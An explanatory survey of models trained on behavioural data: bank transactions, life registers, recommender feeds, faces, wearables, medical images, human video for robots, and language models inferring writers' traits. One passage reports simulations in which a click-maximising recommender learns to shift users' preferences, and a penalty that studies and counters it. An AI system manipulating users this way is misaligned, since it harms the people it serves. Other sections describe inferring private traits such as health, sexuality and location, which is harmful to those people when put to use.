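*Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, a model built for the digital bank Nubank. Every transaction has one token each for the direction of the money, the amount (sorted into 21 bands), the month, the day and the weekday, plus ordinary text tokens for the description. The model learns to predict the next token, as a language model does.

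Take an invented customer with three transactions so far, who then pays 30 for a gym:

| Transaction | Direction | Amount band | Month | Day | Weekday | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,850 | in | 17 | June | 5 | Friday | salary |
| 700 | out | 15 | June | 6 | Saturday | rent |
| 48 | out | 9 | June | 7 | Sunday | supermarket |
| 30 (next) | out | 8 | June | 8 | Monday | gym |
| Probability the model gave each token of the next payment | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

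Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.009, so the loss for the whole payment is −ln 0.009, or 4.7. Suppose a longer history shows the same gym payment on the eighth of every month. A model that has learned this habit might give 0.8 to the amount and 0.9 each to the day and the description, which cuts the loss to 0.5. The model learns habits without being told to look for them, because they make the next payment easier to predict.

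To make each prediction, the model computes a list of numbers from everything it has read so far. The list at the last token draws on the whole history, so Nubank uses it as the customer's profile. In a version with 330 million parameters, the profile has 1,024 numbers, none with a fixed meaning such as "pays rent on time". For lending decisions, Nubank adds a small network, trained on customers whose later repayments are known, that turns the profile into a risk score.

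*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) also predicts the next transaction, using data from the card network Visa. Its model predicted the right merchant 14% of the time and the right merchant category 43% of the time. Visa's network has over 150 million merchants (the model groups rare ones together), so 14% is far better than chance.

*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for the digital bank Revolut that fills in hidden parts of a customer's record using the events before and after them. The record includes payments, trades, taps in the app and messages from the bank.

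### How large are the gains?

Companies have reported several other similar models. Visa has a second one, *TransactionGPT* (2025). *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) describes a model from the payment company Ant International that has about 7 billion parameters. Stripe, which processes online payments for businesses, announced its model in 2025 without a technical paper.

| Model | Training data | Task | Change from an existing system |
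|---|---|---|---|
| Nubank's nuFormer | About 500 billion tokens | Predicting who will be 65 days late with a payment six months later | AUC up 1.25% |
| Revolut's PRAGMA | 24 billion events from 26 million users | Predicting default within a year | AUC up 12.4% |
| Visa's TREASURE | About 6 billion transactions by 30 million cardholders | Detecting abnormal behaviour | Up 111% on an internal measure |
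| Visa's TransactionGPT | Billions of transactions | Detecting anomalies | Up 22% on an internal measure |
| Ant's Antom model | Mainly its own payment records | Detecting payment risk | Loss rate down 37.9% over four months |
| Stripe's model | Tens of billions of transactions | Detecting tests of stolen cards at large businesses | Detection rate up 64% |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who pays.

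The percentages can't be compared with each other. Nubank's 1.25% is three times the improvement that usually makes a business difference, according to Braithwaite and colleagues. Stripe's 64% is a rise in the detection rate from 59% to 97%, according to CryptoSlate's *Stripe unveils AI foundation model for payments and deeper stablecoin integration*, but a detection rate doesn't show how many honest payments the model blocked. The same is true of the 85% in PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026).

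Even within one task, the size of the reported gain depends heavily on the measure. Revolut's gain in credit scoring is 12.4% on one measure but 130.2% on PR-AUC, which focuses on how many of the flagged customers really default. Because defaults are rare, PR-AUC can start very low, and a small rise can then be a large percentage gain. For example, a rise from 0.05 to 0.115 would count as 130%. Revolut doesn't publish the underlying figures.

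Pretraining also accounts for only part of Revolut's headline gain. At 100 million parameters, the pretrained model's PR-AUC was 98% above the old system's but only 13% above that of the same network trained from scratch on the credit task. Without pretraining, the network would therefore have beaten the old system by about 75% by learning from the raw history.

Pretraining seems to help most when few examples have labels. At Revolut, its largest contribution, 18.6%, was in predicting who would open a message about an abandoned loan application, a task with a very small dataset. Ant's pretrained model did better with a quarter of the labels than the same network trained from scratch on all of them. *CARTA* (Chandrahas, Munoz and Bellapu, 2026) reports a similar advantage in detecting fraud with 1% of the labels, although on another dataset a conventional model trained with full supervision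 did better.

Some habits are so regular that larger models predict them hardly any better. For predicting whether a subscription will repeat next month, Revolut's gain over its old system was 5.2% with a 10-million-parameter model and 5.6% with a billion-parameter model. *CADENCE* (2026) also notes how little the gain changes with model size.

Revolut's model did 47.1% worse than the existing system at spotting money laundering. It reads one customer's history at a time, while laundering shows up in the links between accounts. Ant's model includes a map of such links.

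### Income, illness and other things nobody labelled

In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to whole lives. Denmark's national registers record the jobs, salaries, benefits, addresses and diagnoses of about 6 million people. The researchers turned the entries from 2008 to 2015 into sequences and pretrained a model, life2vec, to fill in hidden events and recognise when a sequence was in the wrong order.

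The data gave income as 100 separate tokens, one for each percentile, with nothing to indicate their order. After pretraining, life2vec's internal representations put all 100 in the right order, with the 59th percentile closest to the 58th and 60th. Birth years were also in order, and diagnoses were grouped by branch of medicine. The income tokens presumably ended up in order because people on similar incomes have similar jobs and addresses, and few people's pay changes much in a year.

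Visa's model shows a weaker version of the effect. Merchants in the same country are close together in its representations, and drug stores are near grocery stores. This is unsurprising, because the model's training data included each merchant's country and category.

Savcisens and colleagues then trained life2vec with labels to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, 11% better than the other methods. That is accurate enough to be useful for research, but far from accurate enough to predict an individual's death. Life2vec also predicted answers to four questions about extraversion better than an older type of network, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. The older network also had some predictive power, and Savcisens and colleagues attribute much of life2vec's versatility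 to the data.

*LifeSentence* (2026) uses surveys that follow the same people for years. Given part of a person's life history, its model correctly predicted both the next event and the person's age at the time in 35.3% of cases, about three times as often as the closest deep-learning alternative. When it failed to predict a death, it nearly always predicted a medical diagnosis instead. All the models were worse at predicting events between the ages of 20 and 30, when many events happen close together.

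If a model trained on labels can predict death or personality from people's records, the records contain that information, but a model built for another purpose wouldn't necessarily learn it. Researchers test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the attribute from the frozen model's internal numbers. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) applied a probe to a model that estimated patients' risk of death from medical records with ages removed. The probe identified the right age band, out of nine, 32.5% of the time, against 16% for guessing. The model had learned something about age because age helps to predict death.

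Payment models probably do the same with income and health, but the companies' papers mostly test commercially useful tasks. Nubank improved its income predictions by 7.54%, but it trained that version on customers whose income it knew. *Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery* (2026) uses two of the public test sets for predicting age and gender from bank transactions.

Even a very simple method can infer a lot about people from their purchases. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025) used the records of 4,248 American customers who had also answered a survey. The models were given only whether a customer had ever bought something in each product category, yet they predicted gender with an AUC over 0.9 and diabetes with an AUC over 0.8. The study treats such results as a lower bound, since a retailer has far more data and better models.

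Clicks can be just as revealing. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) predicted personal traits from the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. Given the likes of one Democrat and one Republican, their model could tell which was which 85% of the time. For a gay man and a straight man, it was right 88% of the time.

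These profiles describe accounts, and an account doesn't always represent one person. The Amazon survey asked whether the customer or anyone sharing their household or account had diabetes. A model that finds signs of diabetes in a shopping history can't distinguish a buyer who has it from one who is looking after a parent with it.

Companies already use such inferences. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (2026) describes a bank that uses a language model to work out customers' attributes from their purchases. The model interprets each recurring kind of purchase once, instead of analyzing each customer separately, so the cost doesn't grow with the number of customers. According to the paper, the method resembles an attack on privacy, and advertisers could use the results to show housing or job offers to some groups and not others.

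### Why clicks are a poor guide to what people want

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products each person sees, also learn from behaviour and improve with scale. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a Meta system that treats a user's history as alternating tokens for items and actions, such as a video followed by a skip. With 1.5 trillion parameters, it improved the main measure in live tests by 12.4%. Its quality followed a power law in training compute over a thousandfold range.

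Most of those parameters store information about individual items and features. The part that processes the sequence had at most about 176 million, according to Khrylchenko, Matveev and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters*. They enlarged it to a billion for a music service, and listening time rose by 2.26%.

A better prediction of clicks is not necessarily a better prediction of what people want to see. Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023. Each post's score was a weighted sum of the probabilities of various reactions, including

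0.5 × P(like) + 13.5 × P(reply)

A reply therefore counted as much as 27 likes. A friend's holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply would score 0.077. A political insult with a 2% chance of each would score 0.28 and appear higher in the feed, even if most of the replies were angry. Requests to see less of something had a large negative weight, but few readers make them.

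Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested the effect in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, about 800 Twitter users rated the posts that the algorithm had picked for them and the latest posts from accounts they followed, without the algorithm's selection:

| Political posts that | Picked by the algorithm | Latest posts |
|---|---|---|
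| Expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| Showed hostility to the other side | 46% | 38% |

Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, so clicks are some guide to what people want. But participants did not prefer its political posts, and those posts made them feel worse about the other side.

People's answers may be no more reliable than their clicks, since someone may claim to want serious news and then read gossip. Milli and colleagues reduced this problem by asking people about particular posts they had just seen, although some may still have given the answer that sounded better. When the posts were re-ranked by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but the feeds may have leaned more towards the users' own side.

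### When a recommender changes the people it learns from

A recommender's users may change in response to its predictions while it trains, unlike a language model's training text. Suppose a user is equally interested in sport and politics and clicks on half of the posts shown, or 50 in 100. If 20 political posts in a row shifted the user's interest so that they clicked on 90% of later political posts, showing only politics would bring 10 clicks from the first 20 posts and 72 from the next 80, for a total of 82. A system that learns by reinforcement to maximise total clicks would learn this strategy without anyone intending it.

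In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues found such behaviour in simulations and proposed a remedy. They trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how users' preferences change under different recommenders. Before releasing a new recommender, a developer can use the model to estimate the shifts it would cause, and penalise those that go far beyond the shifts under a recommender considered safe. In the simulations, the penalty prevented the manipulation and the recommender still attracted clicks.

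The researchers simulated the users and chose the rules for how their tastes changed. The study therefore shows that the incentive exists, but not how much real people's tastes change. The effect is hard to measure because tastes also change for other reasons, and few companies let outsiders run experiments on their users.

Some systems openly aim to change behaviour. Revolut used PRAGMA's profiles to choose which message would best bring back customers who had abandoned a loan application. The system did 163.7% better than the bank's earlier method on one measure of how well it matched messages to people, and 10.8% better on another. Neither measure takes into account whether the customer needs the loan.

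A system's own decisions also limit what it can learn from this data. A platform has no clicks on posts that it never showed, and a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Collecting more of the same records doesn't fill these gaps. To fill them, a company has to show some posts, or make some loans, that its current model would have ruled out.

### Does the most user data give a lead in general AI?

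In the 2010s many people expected the companies with the most user data to lead in AI. The investor Kai-Fu Lee argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that the data from China's phones, payments and deliveries would give its companies an advantage.

There is fairly good evidence that more behavioural data improves predictions of the same kind of behaviour. Visa's model kept improving as Yeh and colleagues added cardholders, while the gains from making the model larger levelled off. But records lose value as they age. Revolut trained on only 25 months of events, partly because older ones reflect products and habits that no longer exist. A steady supply of new records may therefore matter more than a large archive.

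There is much less evidence that such data improve general models. Nobody seems to have published the obvious test, which is to train two language models that differ only in whether their data include payments or clicks. Braithwaite and colleagues tried the reverse, starting from language models instead of training from scratch. A model pretrained on Wikipedia did worse than one trained only on transactions, and Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters gave no advantage either. At Revolut, adding a pretrained text model raised PR-AUC in credit scoring by 16.1%, probably because it captured the meaning of payment descriptions better, but made product recommendations 6.4% worse. Language and payments therefore seem to share little beyond the words in the descriptions, although knowledge could still transfer better from payments to language.

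Payments produce plenty of data. Visa handles over 300 billion transactions a year. At Nubank's rate of about 13 tokens per transaction, that is nearly 4 trillion tokens a year, so nine years of transactions would match DeepSeek's 33 trillion. But these records lack breadth. For example, a record of someone buying a chemistry textbook doesn't include any of the chemistry in the book.

The history of the industry also counts against the claim. OpenAI and Anthropic built some of the most capable general models without owning a bank, a shop or a large social network. Meta had clicks from billions of users, but its models did not pull ahead of its competitors'. Google has both user data and strong models, but it also has enormous computing power and many of the field's best researchers, so its success doesn't show which of these mattered.

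User data helps general models when it consists of text people wrote, which is why Reddit could sell access to its posts. Behaviour can also help by showing which text is worth reading. Reddit users' upvotes were used to select the text in OpenWebText, a dataset that helped small models more than the Pile did.

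## What do systems learn from faces, bodies and movement?

A face or a heartbeat belongs to one person, whereas a shopping account may serve a whole household. Systems that learn from recordings of faces or heartbeats often learn to recognise the person, either because that is their task or as a side effect of learning another one.

### How a face becomes a list of numbers

A face recogniser first finds the face in a photograph and crops the picture around it. A neural network then turns the crop into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In *FaceNet*, a system that Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin of Google described in 2015, the list has 128 numbers. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar lists.

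Training uses three photographs at a time: two of one person (a and p) and one of somebody else (n). It adjusts the network to reduce

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.2)

where d is the squared distance between two lists. If the two photographs of the same person are 0.9 apart and the stranger is 1.0 away, the penalty is 0.1. Training pulls the matching pair together and pushes the stranger away until the stranger is at least 0.2 further off. After millions of such comparisons, lighting and camera angle have little effect on the list, because they vary between pictures of the same person. The network never learns names, so it can also compare people who were not in its training data.

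Learning to recognize faces takes many photographs of each of many people. Google trained FaceNet on at least 100 million images of about 8 million people, and on a standard test it correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person for 99.63% of pairs. Few others had such a collection until 2016, when Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a set of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people gathered from the web. Microsoft described them as celebrities, but they included journalists and activists, and nobody had asked for their consent. Microsoft withdrew the dataset in 2019. In 2021, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan reported in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* that copies and derived datasets were still available and that researchers were still using them.

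The faces a system is trained on affect whom it recognises well. When the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019, many wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times more often in some demographic groups than in others. Error rates were high for East Asian faces, among others, except in some algorithms developed in China. The most likely reason is that Chinese developers trained on more East Asian faces.

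Clearview AI built a face search engine from scraped photographs. A police officer uploads a picture, and the software looks for the closest embeddings in a database that held about 3 billion images in 2020 and more than 30 billion by 2023. With 30 billion images, even one false match per million comparisons would produce 30,000 false matches per search, so a close match is a lead to investigate and not proof of identity.

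Embeddings also contain information beyond identity. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) tried to predict 113 attributes from the embeddings of existing face recognisers and succeeded accurately for 74, including age, hair colour and beards. Some of these help to tell people apart, but others, such as glasses, don't help to recognise someone who has taken them off, so training evidently doesn't remove everything irrelevant.

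### What the law allows

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned building or expanding face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security camera footage. It also bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions or sexual orientation, with some exceptions. European regulators had already fined Clearview under data protection law, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. But the company has no office in the EU and says EU law doesn't apply to it.

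The United States has no similar federal ban. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under that law. Clearview settled another case under it in 2022 by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies in the country, though it can still sell to most police forces.

### Watches and sleep clinics

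Models of wearable data learn from records that cover much more time than a photograph. *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple model that reads 27 hourly measures, such as steps, heart rate and walking speed, one week at a time. *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (Narayanswamy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Google's first large sensor model, which reads signals minute by minute and learns to fill in hidden stretches. Google Research's *LSM-2* handles gaps better, such as the hours when a watch is charging. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest version, SensorFM.

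*A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues, 2026) describes SleepFM, a model trained on overnight clinic recordings of brain and muscle activity, heartbeat and breathing.

| Model | Hours of data | People | Average hours per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first model | 40 million | 165,000 | 240 |
| LSM-2 | 40 million | 60,000 | 670 |
| Apple's model | 2.5 billion | 162,000 | 15,000 |
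| SensorFM | 2 billion | 5 million | 400 |
| SleepFM | 585,000 | 65,000 | 9 |

(The SensorFM figure is uncertain. The scaling experiments list 2 billion hours, but Liu and McDuff (2026), in *SensorFM*, Google's announcement, give more than a trillion minutes, which would be about 17 billion hours.)

Apple's model beat a simple baseline of weekly averages, age, sex and body mass index on 39 of 47 questions about medical history and medication, but the typical gain on those was small, at 0.017 in AUC. The gain was much larger for things that change from week to week, such as respiratory infections, where AUC rose from 0.632 to 0.749. Combining the model with an older Apple model that uses pulse data from an optical sensor raised the AUC for pregnancy to 0.921, from 0.864 and 0.873 for the two models separately. This makes sense because pregnancy changes both the body and behavior.

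SensorFM did better than models built on hand-designed measures on 34 of 35 tasks. But *OpenMHC* (2026), which released data from 11,894 people, found that carefully tuned conventional methods remained highly competitive with foundation models.

SleepFM used one night of sleep data to predict later conditions, and reached a C-index of at least 0.75 for 130 of 1,041. The C-index is the share of pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly by risk, so guessing would score about 0.5. SleepFM scored 0.85 for dementia and 0.84 for death, while a model that used only age, sex, body mass index and race scored 0.79 for death. However, most of the people in the data had gone to a sleep clinic because a doctor suspected a problem, so the results may not hold for the general population.

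### Recognising the person

Apple's model told men from women with an AUC of 0.999 and estimated age to within 3.67 years on average. Erturk and colleagues warn that some of its inputs come from formulas that already use age and sex, so some of this information may have leaked in. But leakage is unlikely to be the main explanation, since the model that reads only the pulse had an AUC of 0.997 for sex and estimated age to within 2.89 years.

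The training method is a better explanation. Apple's model learns to give two weeks of data from the same person similar embeddings, and weeks from different people dissimilar ones. Nearly the same method is used for faces. Age and sex are among the easiest ways to tell people apart, so a model trained this way is likely to encode them, even though its purpose is to predict health.

SensorFM seems to have learned some of the same information, though it doesn't have that goal. Adding a person's age, sex and similar details improved its results less than those of the smallest version on 33 of 35 tasks, presumably because it could already infer much of this from the signals.

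Health predictions can therefore depend partly on a person's demographics. SleepFM predicted prostate cancer with an AUC of 0.90, but it received each patient's age and sex along with the sleep recording, and only men get prostate cancer. Across all cancers, a model using only the sleep recording averaged 0.73, the same as a model using only demographic data. The sleep recording did add information for neurological conditions, where the AUC was 0.70, against 0.62 for demographic data alone.

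### More people or more hours per person?

Xu, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Inertia-1*. They trained models on wrist movements from the UK Biobank, a British health study in which about 100,000 people wore a sensor for a week, and varied the number of people and the amount of data from each. Adding people and adding data per person both improved disease prediction. Enlarging the model from about 10 million to 100 million parameters on the same data hardly helped. Visa's payment model similarly gained more from extra cardholders than from extra size.

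Google's results suggest that adding new people improves a model more than adding hours from the same people. The performance of its first model began to level off at around 10 million hours of data. The main dataset had 50 hours from each person, about 8 million in total, and Narayanswamy and colleagues reached 40 million by taking unequal amounts from different people. Most of the data beyond 8 million hours therefore seems to have come from people already in the set. SensorFM went from 5,000 to 5 million people, at about 400 hours each, and its performance was still rising at 5 million. However, Google also made the model larger as it added people, so the improvement can't be credited to the new people alone.

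Adding more recordings of brain activity also brings diminishing returns. In *iBrain* (2026), accuracy on one test of movement (R², where 1 is perfect) rose only from 0.882 with 500 hours of recordings to 0.914 with 7,160 hours, and the gains shrank after 2,000 hours. The paper suggests that recordings from the same person and session largely repeat each other.

Whether more people or more hours per person would help more probably depends on the task. Predicting who has diabetes requires comparing people, so a thousandth week of data from the same person adds little. Detecting that someone is falling ill requires a baseline for that person, so long histories like Apple's should help more. A better experiment would fix the total number of hours and vary how many people they are spread across, for both kinds of task.

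A larger dataset isn't necessarily more diverse, either. Two thirds of the people in Google's first dataset were women, while Apple's study has too few women, older adults and members of ethnic minorities. Participants in both were also people willing to wear a particular brand of watch. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026) notes that evidence for scaling comes largely from similar devices worn in the same place on the body, so it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to a mixture of devices.

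### Sex in the retina and race in X-rays

Medical images contain personal information that doctors can't see. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients (*Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, 2018). The network identified patients' sex with an AUC of 0.97 and their age to within 3.26 years. Eye specialists had not known that such photographs showed a patient's sex.

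Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks could also identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including at hospitals that had supplied no training data. The obvious explanations didn't account for this. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the networks still worked on images filtered so heavily that a radiologist couldn't recognise them as X-rays.

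In both studies, the researchers gave the networks the right answers for sex or race during training, so the results don't show that a network trained to find pneumonia would use this information.

### How the signal becomes a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where the source of an X-ray could serve as a shortcut. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, against 1% from another, and a network could tell almost perfectly where an X-ray came from.

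Suppose a model is given 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals and can detect only which hospital each X-ray came from. Of the 350 patients with pneumonia, 340 are at the first hospital, while 60% of the healthy patients are at the second. If the model gives everyone at the first hospital the same high score and everyone at the second the same low score, its AUC is 0.79, counting ties as half. Within either hospital, it would do no better than chance.

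A model can use a patient's race, sex or age as a shortcut, just as it can use the hospital. If doctors have missed a disease more often in Black patients, the training records will contain too many Black patients marked as healthy. A model that can detect race may then learn to give Black patients lower scores for that disease. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black patients and women as healthy more often than other patients, though that result alone doesn't show that a shortcut was responsible.

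A model can also recognize a condition from signs of its treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on later X-rays. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging*, tested a model with an AUC of 0.87 for this condition. Its AUC was 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on those without one, who were still waiting for a diagnosis.

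### Testing for shortcuts and removing them

A probe can show that a diagnostic model encodes race, but not that it relies on race. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) therefore also resampled their test sets so that the groups had similar ages and rates of disease. This removed part of the difference in error rates between the groups, which shows that the make-up of the test sets had caused that part.

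In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained a series of models to diagnose disease, varying how strongly each was pushed to encode age. If the gap in accuracy between age groups grows as the models encode more about age, they are probably using age as a shortcut. If the gap stays the same, the developer should look for another cause. This test is more convincing than a probe because it changes the suspected cause and measures the effect.

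Removing information about a patient's age or race from a model also removes useful evidence if the attribute is medically relevant. Older people do have more heart disease, for example. Any gain in fairness may also not carry over to new settings. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed demographic shortcuts and closed the gaps between groups at the hospitals whose data a model was trained on, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest at new hospitals. The models that encoded the least demographic information tended to be fairer in those.

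Some of the signal may come from the equipment rather than the body. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, Lotter (2024) found that how technicians take and process an X-ray affects a model's guess about race. Correcting for these differences reduced the bias in diagnosis, and a hospital can do this without recording anyone's race.

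### Turning human video into robot data

Machines can also learn to move from people's movements. Developers usually train robots on demonstrations in which a person steers the robot remotely, but these are slow and expensive to collect. Video from a camera worn on a person's head is cheaper, but it shows a hand instead of a robot's gripper and doesn't include the commands a robot would need to repeat the action. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) surveys ways to work around these problems, including predicting an action's effects and redrawing the video with a robot in it.

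Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ego2Robot*, redrew about 1,940 hours of first-person video as 18,561 hours of training data for 15 kinds of robot arm. Their software works as follows:

1. It locates 21 points on each hand in every frame.
2. It replaces the hand with a two-fingered gripper. One finger goes at the thumb, and the other at a point 70% of the way from the middle fingertip to the index fingertip. If the thumb is at 0 cm along a line, the index finger at 6 and the middle finger at 7, the gripper opens 6.3 cm.
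3. It smooths the path. Training also slows the movement by a factor of 1.7 to 4, because people move faster than remotely controlled robots.
4. It erases the person's arms and fills in the background.
5. It searches for a place where the robot's base could stand and still reach every point, then draws the robot into the scene, behind any object that is nearer the camera.
6. It discards impossible or jerky movements, and a vision-language model checks that the result still shows the intended task.

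The 18,561 hours contain only the original 1,940 hours of human activity, so they resemble augmented text more than new text. Fifteen versions of every hour would have made 29,100 hours, and filtering removed about a third. (*Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process that turned 1,933 hours into 24,808.) Without any robot data in pretraining, going from one type of arm to 15 raised success on a simulated test only from 31.7% to 33.5%.

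Mixing the converted video with real robot data worked better. Every model below trained on the same number of frames and then practised on the same robot demonstrations:

| Pretraining data | Normal conditions | Randomised scenes | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 62.2% | 50.9% | 29.3% |
| Equal parts robot and converted video | 68.1% | 53.5% | 39.6% |
| Three parts converted video to one part robot | 64.1% | 49.2% | 40.0% |

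Since the amount of data was the same, the gain must come from its content. The largest gain was with unfamiliar objects, which fits the idea that human video adds breadth. In Wang and colleagues' tests on a real robot, adding about seven minutes of converted video per scene, together with the mixed pretraining, raised the success rate by 14 points for putting blocks in a drawer and 13 points for inserting a screw.

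### Can video do for movement what text did for language?

So far, more human video keeps improving results. *EgoScale* (2026) used 20,854 hours and found that prediction error fell steadily each time the data was multiplied, and that models with lower error performed better on real robots. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the robotics company Dyna increased its data from 1,000 to a million hours without seeing the gains level off, and the Chinese retailer JD found the same between about 5,300 and 53,000 hours.

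A million hours of video is still small compared with the largest published text datasets, which hold tens of thousands of times what one person hears and reads by adulthood. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, so a million hours equals the waking experience of fewer than nine people that age. YouTube receives that much video in a day and a half, though little of it shows hands at work from the worker's own viewpoint. There is therefore plenty of room to collect more, and variety should matter more than hours. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites one study of over 4,000 hours in which making the data more diverse helped more than adding more of it, and another in which too much human video relative to robot data made the results worse.

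Every web page is an example of the output a language model has to produce, whereas a video doesn't directly show a robot what to output. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, argues that robotics has found "a pipeline, not a corpus", because people have to convert, check and ground each recording before a robot can use it. In one experiment that *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes, the full conversion process gave a 51% success rate, compared with 3% for training directly on human video.

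A pipeline might be enough if it takes little human labor. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), training on converted video alone matched training on 50 remotely controlled demonstrations per task and took about a third of the working hours, though only on four tasks of a kind the system had already learned. *EgoStudy* (2026) cites a case in which carefully selected human demonstrations worked better for pretraining than an equal amount of robot data. Human video may therefore come to supply most of the pretraining data, with robot data used to train each machine on how its own body works.

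Video lacks some of the information a robot needs. A video of somebody tightening a screw doesn't show how hard they turned it, and Ego2Robot's two-fingered gripper also loses most of what the fingers did. Robots will have to get the missing information from touch sensors, gloves that measure force, or their own attempts.

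## What do language models learn about the people whose text they predict?

A language model learns only from words, but it can predict them better if it can tell what kind of person is writing, because the next word depends on what the writer knows, wants and feels. Payment models learn customers' habits for the same reason, though text reveals more, since people write about almost everything.

### Two writers and one unfinished sentence

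In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) gave GPT-3 a scene in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the text described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat predicted both would fall at the same rate. When the text said Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat wrongly predicted the ball would land first.

Suppose the unfinished sentence is "The ball and the leaf will land", and that a physicist would continue with "together" 95% of the time and a novice 10% of the time. If the two kinds of writer are equally common, a model with no other information should give "together" a probability of 0.525. Now suppose that an earlier sentence mentions air resistance in a way that a physicist is nine times as likely to write. The chance that the writer is a physicist rises to 0.9, and the probability of "together" becomes

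0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865

When a model uses clues about the writer, its loss falls from 0.64 to 0.15 if the next word is "together" and rises from 0.74 to 2.00 if it isn't. The next word is something else only 13.5% of the time, so the average loss falls from 0.66 to 0.40. Training therefore rewards a model for using these clues, even though nobody has labelled the writers.

Andreas tested whether a language model learns about authors from their text alone, using an artificial encyclopedia. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. A probe of the network's internal state early in an article identified the type of author 98% of the time. Setting the starting state to the average for the first type made the network write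 that type's statements 89% of the time, so the information affected what it wrote. The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, since it wrote as each type of author about a third of the time.

Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit of the network came to track the reviewer's attitude and predicted with 92% accuracy whether the rating was good or bad. Fixing that unit at a high value made the network write praise, and a low value made it write complaints.

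### Age, place and income from old posts

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested how much models can infer about real writers. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles, worked out what they could about each writer by hand, and asked nine models to do the same. GPT-4's first guess agreed with theirs 85.5% of the time:

| Attribute | GPT-4's accuracy |
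|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

In one example comment, the writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. Software that removes names, places and other direct clues lowered GPT-4's accuracy on location only to about 55%. The software helped most when writers had stated the information outright, and least when the clue was dialect or habit.

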